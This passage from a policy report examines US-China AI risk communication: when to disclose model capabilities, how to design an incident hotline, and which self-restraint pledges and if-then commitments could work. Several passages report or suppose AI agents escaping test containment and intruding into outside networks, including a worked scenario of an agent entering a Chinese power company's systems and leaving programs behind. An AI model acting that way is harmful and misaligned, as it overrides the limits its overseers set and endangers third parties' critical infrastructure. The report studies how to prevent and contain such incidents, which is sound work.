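| Same notice, slight risk of provoking an attack | 2% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 4 | 3 | No |
| Same notice, larger risk of provoking an attack | 2% | 1.5% | 1% | 4 | −5 | No |
| Shorter notice without the most sensitive details | 2% | 1.6% | 0 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
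| Incident notification while an AI agent is inside the rival's network | 10% | 4% | 0 | 2 | 60 | Yes, clearly |

The shorter notice does slightly less to prevent a misjudgement but reveals much less, so its net benefit is 3 instead of 1. The incident notification has a much higher net benefit because the rival can already see an intrusion and may be deciding how to respond. A capability disclosure usually concerns a danger the rival has not yet noticed, so there is less immediate confusion to clear up.

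No official can estimate the chance of a war to a tenth of a percentage point, so the rule will not settle close cases. It is more useful for exposing bad arguments. People who favour disclosure because a war would be catastrophic, which makes L large, must also explain why the notice would change what Beijing does. If p₀ and p₁ are equal, revealing information is not justified, however large L is. Opponents must estimate what Beijing would learn from the notice that it could not learn from satellites, spies or newspapers.

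The rule also omits some benefits. Chinese grid operators could use the notice to protect themselves, which would matter to Washington if a third party stole the model. Beijing might also disclose something useful in return, although it may have less to offer.

### Why the leader gives away more

The United States appears to have a large lead in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They put it at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

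The gap was larger by the end of the month. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, puts the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about 18 times the estimate for Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, less than a tenth of the American site's current capacity. US export controls also constrain chip production in China, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

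This comparison does not directly measure the gap between the countries' best models. A company can spread its work over several sites, and several companies, including Anthropic, share Colossus 2. Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip. But a country with much less computing power will find it harder to do the largest training runs, so it will probably have fewer capabilities that its rival has not already seen.

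If both states reported every model above the same threshold, most of the notices would therefore go from Washington to Beijing. China might learn of abilities that its own companies were a year from matching, while American officials might read about Chinese models that matched what American models could do months earlier. Checking the reports could widen the imbalance, because the leader has more technical secrets to lose. Vaynman and Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that monitoring AI would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets.

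The leader may still gain from a lopsided exchange. Under the rule above, Washington benefits when Beijing stops misjudging American intentions or abilities, even if Washington learns nothing in return. Beijing also has more to be wrong about when the American lead is large, which may raise p₀. But an accurate picture of a very large lead could frighten Beijing more than its own guesses did, in which case *a* rises as well.

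Incident notifications should be more balanced because accidents do not depend only on capability. A weaker model with poor safeguards can break into a foreign network, since basic methods can be enough, as they were in the Claude and Gemini test incidents. China would have about as much reason as the United States to want a prompt explanation.

Declarations of computing power are less sensitive than they look, at least for large sites. Without access to Horinger, Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on and around its buildings, estimated from this how much power the computers could draw, and combined the result with data on Huawei's chip sales. Moving fans and water vapour suggested which buildings were in use. A foreign intelligence service could do the same for Colossus 2, probably better. But satellite images can't show what a model can do, so capability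 results remain the riskiest thing for a leader to share.

### Lowering the cost

A state can report ranges instead of exact scores. The grid notice gives the model's success rate as at least one attempt in ten, which is enough to show that the danger is real. A series of exact scores would also reveal how quickly the company was improving its models. The two governments should agree on the ranges beforehand, since a sender that chose new ones for every notice could hide a sudden jump. A range must also be narrower than the recipient's own estimate. If China declared that Horinger had between 30,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents, Washington would learn nothing, because Cottier and Bye's interval is already narrower.

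Delay reduces what a rival can gain by copying or stealing a model, but leaves the rival guessing in the meantime. If, in the invented example, the benefit of 5 builds up evenly over a year, waiting three months would reduce it to 3.75. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it also cut the harm from leaks from 4 to less than 2.75. Even a shorter delay can make telling the rival pointless when developers release models soon after they start using them internally. If Washington had waited two months after internal use of Mythos began, it would have told Beijing about the model more than two weeks after Anthropic announced it publicly.

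If a disclosure would point to a software flaw, the sender can wait until a fix is ready. The disclosure would then give attackers little to use against the sender's updated systems. But Chinese operators may depend on the same software, and they would remain exposed while American operators prepared. Power grid control systems can also take a long time to update, so a promise to disclose "after the fix" could become a reason never to disclose. A deadline would prevent this. In the meantime, the sender could recommend general precautions, as the grid notice does. If an incident has already reached the other country, the sender needs to give notice immediately and can disclose the flaw later.

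The least risky option is to share safety methods and keep capability results secret, which is close to what Bessent proposed for the November talks. It does little to correct a misjudgement about a particular model. Some methods are also useful beyond safety. Patell and Guest note that both developers and governments want models that reliably follow their specifications, so techniques for this could help a rival build better products or weapons. Methods for containing a model during a test carry less of that risk. A procedure for confirming that a test system has no internet connection could have prevented the Claude and Gemini break-ins, and Washington could give it to Beijing without revealing anything about what either model can do.

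## Setting up and running the channel

IAPS has published the most detailed design for the AI incident channel that the United States and China plan to build. The channel would connect the US State Department with China's Foreign Ministry, and technical experts would support each. Earlier lines between the two countries suggest that getting a reply will be harder than setting up the equipment. In most crises those lines failed because nobody in Beijing would answer, so the new channel has to make it easy and safe for a junior official to reply.

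### Earlier hotlines

The line that Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963 carried written messages, not phone calls. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) notes that text gave each side time to read carefully before responding. Each government wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour. The two governments used the line dozens of times during the Cold War, and in 1983 US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises".

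The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, are a closer model for an AI channel. Staff in both capitals are on duty around the clock and exchange notices in fixed formats, including notices of missile launches. Because most of this traffic is routine, staff know the equipment and the forms before anything goes wrong. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for serious cyber incidents too, which sets a precedent for extending an existing channel to a new technology.

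Lines between Washington and Beijing have a poorer record. The two governments set up a leaders' line in 1998, a Defense Telephone Link in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Clinton's call. In 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' line then went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland write that China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. The two accounts may describe different calls. In 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call on the Defense Telephone Link, which American officials thought existed for that kind of event.

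The defence link is also slow. Elmgren and Koh point out that a call requires 48 hours' notice, whereas Mythos 5's harmful software reached outside systems within about an hour.

The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the US election. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Beijing welcomed this call because it feared imminent American military action and wanted to know what Washington intended. In the balloon case, Beijing had a grievance but no such fear. This is mildly encouraging for AI alerts, because a government that finds an unknown intruder in its power grid has good reason to want an explanation.

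Freeman and McFarland give several reasons why Beijing stays silent, and two affect the channel's design. First, Chinese leaders tend to see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make the United States feel safe enough to take risks near China. They could likewise see an AI channel as a licence for American companies to run careless tests. Washington could answer this objection by reporting what the company changed after each accident. Second, lower-level Chinese officials who talk directly to a foreign government expose themselves to charges of foreign influence, so they wait until the leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days.

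### The IAPS proposal and its alternatives

Elmgren and Koh set out seven principles for the channel in a preview of their research, published after the leaders' May summit. It would be bilateral, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and more members would add delay and competing agendas. It would be narrow, and regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep it in working order. It would be voluntary and purely for communication, with no enforceable commitments and no advantage for either side. It would cover shared risks such as accidents, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Both governments would formally recognise it, keep investing in it and provide for its renewal. Civilian agencies would run it, since military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political dispute. The two sides could widen its scope or membership later.

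These terms make the channel easy to accept but also easy to ignore, since a government that stayed silent would break no promise. Lonergan (2026) makes a similar point in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* about the official plan, which has no means of enforcement or verification. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS sees this modesty as a strength. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he says that such a mechanism requires the two sides only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

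Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers that would set when the two sides use the channel and how it works in each case. They do not define the tiers in their preview, but they say the tiers draw on the Frontier Model Forum's (2026) distinctions between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. One tier might therefore cover routine exchanges, another formal alerts, and the third joint handling of an emergency.

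IAPS has since developed the idea in two ways. In September, Godek and Elmgren recommended a standing dialogue with a coordinating group and several subgroups. Participants would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review past incidents. The alert line would be one product of this larger body, whose members would already know each other. A later IAPS memo, *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, focuses on getting the line running quickly and recommends a standard written template for serious incidents.

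Asia Society is less confident that the governments are ready. It expects the process to take at least one to two years and to end with expert bodies discussing testing under the supervision of diplomats and security officials. Its main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran that channel, and it did not survive the change of US administration. IAPS and Asia Society agree that experts must take part, but IAPS would start before the supporting institutions are mature. For an incident line, IAPS has the better case, because a duty officer can pass on a factual warning without having authority over any model. Asia Society's objection is stronger for capability disclosures, where someone must judge what a test result means.

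The Institute for Security and Technology emphasizes practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published the day the September summit ended, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) calls for manuals and guidelines for handling a crisis, because a hotline alone does little to prevent officials from misunderstanding each other.

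Unlike the others, a short paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, gives specific numbers. Governments would report within 48 hours any AI incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000 or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. These thresholds look too low for an emergency line. The British think tank CLTR counted 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026, according to Huxiu, or about ten a day. Most were probably minor, but if only a tenth qualified, the desks would still handle about one alert a day.

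The paper also counts its 48-hour reporting deadline from the incident, so a report on the Hugging Face break-in would have been due a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Counting from when the developer discovers the problem would be fairer, but it would reward companies that monitor their models badly.

None of these designs would carry a message like the sample notice about the power-grid model. Elmgren and Koh would also exclude intelligence exchange and wider governance disputes. The two sides could use the same equipment for capability disclosures, but they would have to agree to that separately. These disclosures could usually wait for office hours, when people with the right expertise are at work.

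### Who should answer

A leaders' line reaches the people who can call off a military response. But neither president can interpret technical evidence such as server logs, and Jiang's silence in 1999 shows how easily a leader can turn a call into a matter of prestige. The line makes more sense as a second step, if a warning has not calmed things down.

A military line would suit a case like the Chinese cargo ship, and Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world. If an AI agent is loose in a company's network, a civilian desk with technical staff is the better first contact, because the recipient most urgently needs to find the agent and shut it out.

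Elmgren and Koh propose that the State Department lead the US side of the channel, with support from CAISI. State already runs the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where a diplomat is director and a senior military officer is deputy. An "AI Risk Reduction Center" could copy this arrangement, with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. CAISI knows the companies and their models, though its leadership is unsettled.

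In practice the Treasury has led the talks, which Elmgren and Koh's plan did not anticipate. Asia Society warns that coordinating the other agencies will by itself stretch Bessent's small staff. Bessent could keep political charge of the dialogue while the State Department monitored the channel around the clock, since handling alerts does not require a finance ministry. Asia Society does not see the NSA as an obvious participant in the early stages, despite its expertise, because it is an intelligence agency.

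On the Chinese side, Elmgren and Koh would likewise pair the Foreign Ministry, State's natural counterpart, with the CAC, which has the technical knowledge. They also consider putting the CAC in the lead, which would connect the line directly to experts. The CAC is both a party organ and a state body, and they would have it take part as a state body. Within the Foreign Ministry, the line could go to the department for North America, which led for China at Geneva, or to the arms control department, whose head, Sun Xiaobo, co-chaired China's AI talks with Britain. The arms control department seems better suited to run an alert line because Sun already coordinates AI affairs.

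Companies have no formal place in the official plan. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that American officials intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Whether or not they do, every frontier developer needs a phone number it can call at any hour. Its engineers should answer foreign questions through their own government, which can remove trade secrets and make sure China receives one consistent account.

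### Wording the message and proving who sent it

As in 1963, each side could write in its own language, so that no one would have to draft an urgent message in a foreign one. The sender could attach a translation marked as unofficial. The two governments would need an agreed glossary, because several common terms are easy to misread. In English, for example, "agent" can mean an AI program or a spy, while Chinese uses different words for the two. A translator who chose the wrong one could turn "our agent entered your network" into an admission of espionage.

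The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a "safety incident" may sound like an attack. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a risk to the security of the party and the regime as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore count a chatbot spreading forbidden political content as a serious incident, a view American officials would be unlikely to accept. Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks, the categories used in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI. An alert line would suit misuse and malfunctions, but systemic risks mostly build up too slowly for one.

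The governments could base the form on a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the draft turns the OECD's reporting framework into a minimal set of data needed to describe an AI incident. Beijing may find an international form easier to accept than one that Washington wrote. But the draft does not settle who should run a reporting system or which incidents count, so the two governments would still have to negotiate the most disputed points.

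The recipient must also know that a message is genuine. AI can now imitate an official's voice and face, so a phone call from a stranger proves little. A digital signature is more reliable. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a code, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a word, the check fails. Diplomats could exchange the public keys in person, much as embassies delivered the coding tapes for the 1963 line, which also let each side protect its messages without revealing its best ciphers. A valid signature confirms the sender and the wording, but the sender may still be mistaken or lying.

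Christian Ruhl, a risk expert cited by Freeman and McFarland, argues that a text-only system is easier to protect from damage than one that carries calls. The desks still need a fallback in case an attack disables the main line or someone steals a cryptographic key. If a message fails the signature check, the duty officer could phone the other desk on a number exchanged in advance or ask the embassy to confirm the message.

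### Acknowledgements, questions and records

Ruhl also proposes letting the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. This may be the most useful feature for a line to Beijing. A duty officer who presses a button marked "received and read" is not negotiating with a foreigner or taking a position, and so does not need the leadership's permission. The sender learns that a person has seen the warning, which an automatic receipt would not show.

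No official text sets a deadline for acknowledging a warning. One hour would be reasonable, because reading a short notice takes minutes and China's critical infrastructure operators already have one hour to report cyber incidents. A technical answer takes longer, perhaps six hours for a first reply. A single deadline for both would have to be long enough for the technical answer, and the sender would not know in the meantime whether anyone had read the warning.

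Follow-up questions are valuable but awkward, because they can drift into intelligence gathering. To clean its network, the recipient needs to know when the agent entered, which accounts it used and whether it left any programs behind, but not how the model was trained. A list of standard questions, agreed in advance, would help both sides see when a request went too far. The sender could then decline to answer without seeming to hide the accident.

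Both desks should keep the same numbered log of messages, with times and both language versions, because experts still give conflicting accounts of who called whom in 2001 and how long the silence lasted. The rules for final reports and records in the EU's code of practice for AI companies would also work well here. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the code, a company submits a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident and keeps the documents for at least five years. Its four-week interval between updates on an unresolved incident is far too long while an agent is loose.

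The two sides should test the line every day and hold larger drills without warning. A daily message checks the equipment, while a surprise drill also checks whether the night shift can find a translator and an engineer. Drill messages should be clearly labeled as exercises, because a realistic message about an imaginary break-in could otherwise cause the panic the line exists to prevent.

### One alert by the clock

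Suppose that the American and Chinese governments have set up desks along the lines IAPS proposes, and that an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and enters a Chinese power company's network. It enters at 18:30 Washington time on Friday 5 February 2027, and the American company notices an hour and a half later. In Beijing it is the morning of Lunar New Year's Day, and most offices are empty.

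| Time since detection | Washington / Beijing | Who acts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Fri 20:00 / Sat 09:00 | Monitoring software at the American company flags traffic leaving the test. The engineer on call investigates. | The engineer lets the test continue, as OpenAI's staff did after an alarm in June 2026. |
| 0:40 | 20:40 / 09:40 | The engineer stops the agent, saves the logs and sees that it reached a Chinese power company. | Managers want to be certain before they tell anyone. |
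| 1:00 | 21:00 / 10:00 | The power company's staff notice the intrusion. | They see only a skilled attack from the United States. |
| 1:30 | 21:30 / 10:30 | The American company calls CAISI's duty officer. | CAISI has nobody on duty on a Friday night. |
| 2:00 | 22:00 / 11:00 | The power company reports the attack to the Chinese authorities. | Security officials start to plan a response. |
| 2:30 | 22:30 / 11:30 | CAISI and State agree that the event calls for an alert. State asks the NSA whether a US operation could explain the traffic. | Agencies argue over the wording, or the NSA will not say. |
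| 2:45 | 22:45 / 11:45 | State sends a short notice: what happened, where, that the engineer has stopped the agent, and that the cause is unknown. | A poor translation makes the accident sound deliberate. |
| 3:05 | 23:05 / 12:05 | The Foreign Ministry's duty officer acknowledges the notice. | The officer waits for permission. |
| 3:20 | 23:20 / 12:20 | The CAC receives the notice and matches it with the power company's report. | The notice stays at the Foreign Ministry over the holiday. |
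| 5:00 | Sat 01:00 / 14:00 | The CAC asks when the agent entered and whether it left anything behind. | American officials take the questions for spying. |
| 6:30 | 02:30 / 15:30 | CAISI replies that the agent entered at 07:30 Beijing time and left programs on two machines. | Company lawyers hold back the logs. |
| 11:00 | 07:00 / 20:00 | The power company removes the programs and finds no damage to its grid controls. | Staff find an older, unrelated intrusion and blame the agent. |
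| 20:00 | 16:00 / Sun 05:00 | State confirms that no copy of the agent is running. The Foreign Ministry confirms that the network is clean. Both desks record the all-clear. | One side declares the incident over too early. |

The most dangerous period is the 80 minutes from 2:00 to 3:20, when Chinese authorities know about an attack on the power grid and have no explanation for it. The danger may last longer for the security ministries and the armed forces, which do not answer to the CAC and will not see the notice until someone passes it on. Chinese procedures may not help them much. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a leading standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies mention the risks of frontier models only briefly.

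Of the 185 minutes between detection and acknowledgement, 165 pass before the American notice leaves Washington. An instant reply from Beijing would save only 20 minutes. The two governments would gain more from round-the-clock staffing at CAISI and from companies that call before they are certain. The delay in the Hugging Face case was also on the sender's side. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that OpenAI spoke up five days after its victim did.

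The existing defence link would have been too slow to help. If State had requested a call at 2:45, the earliest slot would have been late on Sunday evening in Washington, more than a day after the all-clear.

State's question to the NSA protects the credibility of the whole channel, so officials should not cut it to save time. American intelligence might have its own operation inside the network that the agent entered. If State told Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and Chinese investigators then found American spying tools, Beijing would probably never believe another notice. State should therefore describe only the agent's activity and make no promises about anything else in the network.

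The agent might also run on an unreleased model. The first notice can call it "an AI agent under test", which is all the power company needs to know. If the CAC asked which model it was, CAISI could decline to answer, because that information belongs in a capability disclosure.

### How an outsider could tell whether it works

Outsiders will not see the channel's messages, but they can test it by asking whether each government has appointed a duty officer. The officer's name can stay secret as long as the office, its hours and its chain of command are public. The channel did not meet this test in early December 2026.

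The governments could also publish how often each desk acknowledged an unannounced drill on time. Frequent drills are more likely to reveal an unreliable desk. A desk that answers only 80% of drills on time has a 41% chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row, but a 7% chance of passing twelve monthly ones. Some drills should fall at night and on public holidays in both countries.

Evidence that the channel is used during a political dispute is harder to fake. Elmgren and Koh note that China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant during the disputes of 2022 and 2023 without ever formally suspending it, so a line's official status is weak evidence that it is in use. After the next round of sanctions or a clash over Taiwan, reporters could ask both governments whether the daily test messages had continued, and compare the answers.

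The most demanding test is whether a real alert receives a reply with technical content. A government could acknowledge every message within minutes without ever providing a useful fact. Outsiders might learn whether replies were useful from a joint summary after an incident, or from a victim's confirmation that it had received the time of entry or a list of affected machines. A long silence could mean that there had been no serious incidents or that nobody had reported them. Researchers could check by asking whether the other government had received alerts about incidents that companies later made public.

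An incident line could pass all of these tests without either side learning anything about the other's unreleased models. Better evidence that a capability channel works would be a case in which one government told the other about a model before its developer announced it.

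## Choosing self-restraint commitments

Even if Washington told Beijing about every dangerous American model, both governments would remain free to use and improve such models. A self-restraint commitment could limit how a state uses AI, who else can obtain it, how companies use it internally, or how large a model they may train. Promises about a government's own use are the easiest to make because the government commands the people who must keep them. Limits on companies' internal use and training would affect unreleased models more, but a government can promise them only if it can control its companies.

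### What a promise can limit

The 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions limits how states use AI, and a promise not to attack civilian infrastructure with AI would do the same. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes close to this idea in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, listing cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure among the subjects on which China and the US could cooperate. The promise could build on a voluntary norm from 2015, when a group of UN experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed to oppose cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law.

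An AI pledge could easily repeat a gap in that norm. In 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to American energy, water and transport networks, apparently to disrupt them in a future conflict. The gap is that hackers who wait inside a network have not yet damaged anything. The drafters of an AI pledge would have to decide whether to forbid AI agents from entering a power company's control system or only from switching off the power. Forbidding entry would give more protection but would also restrict spying, which neither government is likely to give up.

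Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors is a limit on spread. A rule in a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, could make this aim specific. Under this rule, if a model could guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A government could promise to impose this rule on its own companies. It would benefit even if its rival did nothing, since terrorists might use a stolen model against either country.

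Such a promise is harder to accept when it covers open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards. The Carnegie primer says there is a case for forbidding the open release of a model this dangerous, but does not settle the question because open models also have large benefits. Chinese companies are especially competitive in open models, so a ban would probably hurt China more. Cai warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open models.

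Anthropic's chief executive has made the most concrete proposal for internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested that US law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. The proposal concerns domestic law, but the United States and China could each promise to enforce the same rule.

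The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on when it starts. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start it only when the company releases the model to the public. Patel reasons that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. For Mythos, a 60-day wait would have ended on 25 April 2026 if it had begun with internal use, but on 8 August if it had begun with the public release of Fable 5. Patel's version would also let foreign officials try any model that was helping to build the next one. However, it would give companies a reason to release dangerous models sooner, which conflicts with limiting their spread.

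Scher and colleagues propose limiting AI development by capping training compute. Their draft agreement also restricts research on algorithms, since developers could otherwise keep improving models without exceeding the cap. They acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

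### Unilateral pledges, parallel pledges and treaties

A unilateral pledge is the quickest kind of commitment because it needs no negotiation. In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth to their target. Five months earlier, a Russian test of this kind had scattered debris in orbit. By the end of 2023, more than 30 other countries had made the same promise, but China and Russia had not. Both had voted against a December 2022 UN resolution that urged every state to make it.

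The pledge therefore spread mainly among countries that had never destroyed a satellite in a test, and the rivals that mattered most did not join. It also required little of the United States, which could keep its missiles and test them without destroying a satellite. The pledge's great strength is that it is easier to check than most promises about AI would be. Many countries can track the debris from a destructive test, so a breach would be hard to hide or explain away.

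Parallel pledges can achieve more when both leaders want the same result. On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush promised to withdraw all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy them. He also promised to stop deploying tactical nuclear weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in "normal circumstances". Bush feared that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union changed. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar pledges eight days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, the United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons, about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles, in 2003.

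Russia's record is harder to judge. It gathered the Soviet weapons on its own territory, and in 2007 a Russian general listed cuts of 30% to 60% in several categories. But estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 had ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, so outsiders did not know how many weapons those percentages represented. The US State Department complained in 2005 that Russia had not publicly accounted for several types of weapon. The two countries have not agreed on any further limits on these weapons or exchanges of information about them. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons (TNW)*, Sokov calls them the least regulated category of nuclear weapons covered by arms control.

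The 1991 pledges still removed thousands of weapons from service faster than a treaty could have. A similar exchange on AI would need a better starting count. If the two governments promised to restrict access to every model above some level of danger, neither could judge the other's progress without knowing roughly how many such models the other had. Each would need to make at least a limited capability disclosure before or alongside the pledge.

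In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi said that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. This was a political understanding, and each government published its own text, as they did again in September 2026. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the understanding can explain only part of it. In December 2018, US officials accused China of breaking the promise when they charged two Chinese nationals over a long hacking campaign. China denied this.

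The promise was weak partly because it depended on the purpose of a theft. It permitted ordinary espionage, so copying jet engine designs broke it only if the aim was to help a Chinese company compete. A promise not to use AI for "offensive purposes" would have the same weakness. Forbidding specific acts, such as disabling a power grid, would leave less room for argument about motives.

A treaty gives both sides a single text with definitions, a procedure for disputes and rules for withdrawal. It takes much longer to negotiate than a less formal promise and does not guarantee compliance. For example, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Less formal promises can also have legal force. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests, because it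 had intended to be bound.

The best form for a commitment depends on what it limits. A unilateral pledge suits the secure storage of dangerous models, because the state protects itself by keeping the pledge. Parallel pledges suit limits on military use, since each leader can give the necessary orders. A treaty is safer for a cap on training, where secret cheating would do the most harm.

### If-then commitments

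An if-then commitment lets two governments promise now what they will do if a dangerous capability arrives, even if they disagree about whether that will happen next year or never. In the Carnegie primer's general form, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if necessary to make sure they are.

In the primer's example, the "if" is a tripwire that a model crosses when it can give a malicious user a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The user might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting this help, and must protect the weights from terrorists. A developer that can't meet both conditions should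 not release the model or even store it.

Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be the definitive experiment, but nobody can ethically run it. Testers can use harmless substitutes or question the model about the hardest steps, but they can never entirely rule out the capability. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

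When the primer appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies along these lines, and 16 companies had announced at a summit in Seoul that they would write them. Only one of the 16, Zhipu, was a Chinese developer of frontier models. That December, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed their own commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that both sets of commitments covered testing for severe threats and openness about what models could do. However, only the Seoul text centred on red lines and what companies would do on reaching them. Singer suggests that China may have seen red lines as too restrictive while it was trying to boost its economy. An if-then agreement between the two governments would therefore require more of Chinese companies than their own commitments did.

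Anthropic has since weakened its version, in which it had promised to pause development and deployment as needed to keep risks acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

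Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. First, if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances, but does not promise to. The policy doesn't require a delay if competitors are close behind and careless, although the danger may be greatest then.

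The Carnegie primer describes an "escape clause" that lets a developer stop complying if someone outside the agreement is close to building a more capable model. A state would probably want the same protection. Two states might promise that if either country's testers find that a model can do most of the work of AI researchers, both will bar companies from using such models for AI research for 90 days. This would work only if each government told the other when its own testers got that result.

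The two governments would also need a way to change the definition. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and concedes that the threshold has been difficult to apply. Treaties rarely change that quickly. The governments could put the obligation in the main text and the definition in a technical annex that experts from both sides review every six months.

### How a limit ends

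In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a cap on training compute should loosen or end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI but are much further behind. The cap would rise in stages as the parties met certain conditions. None of the arms control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed defined a success condition that would end its restrictions. They mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

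A good condition for lifting the cap would measure whether the risk had fallen, leave states enough control over their own policy, be easy to check and have a successful precedent. Finke ranks these qualities in that order, and no condition has them all. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the cap's last months preparing a huge training run. The absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety while the cap holds, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A panel of experts might judge the risk best, but governments may not accept its verdict.

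Finke therefore recommends a compromise. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives researchers time to learn what safety requires, but it postpones the hardest negotiation. The parties could still be just as divided in the fifth year, and either could then let the agreement lapse.

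A state could also withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would be free to respond by the time that country was ready to compete.

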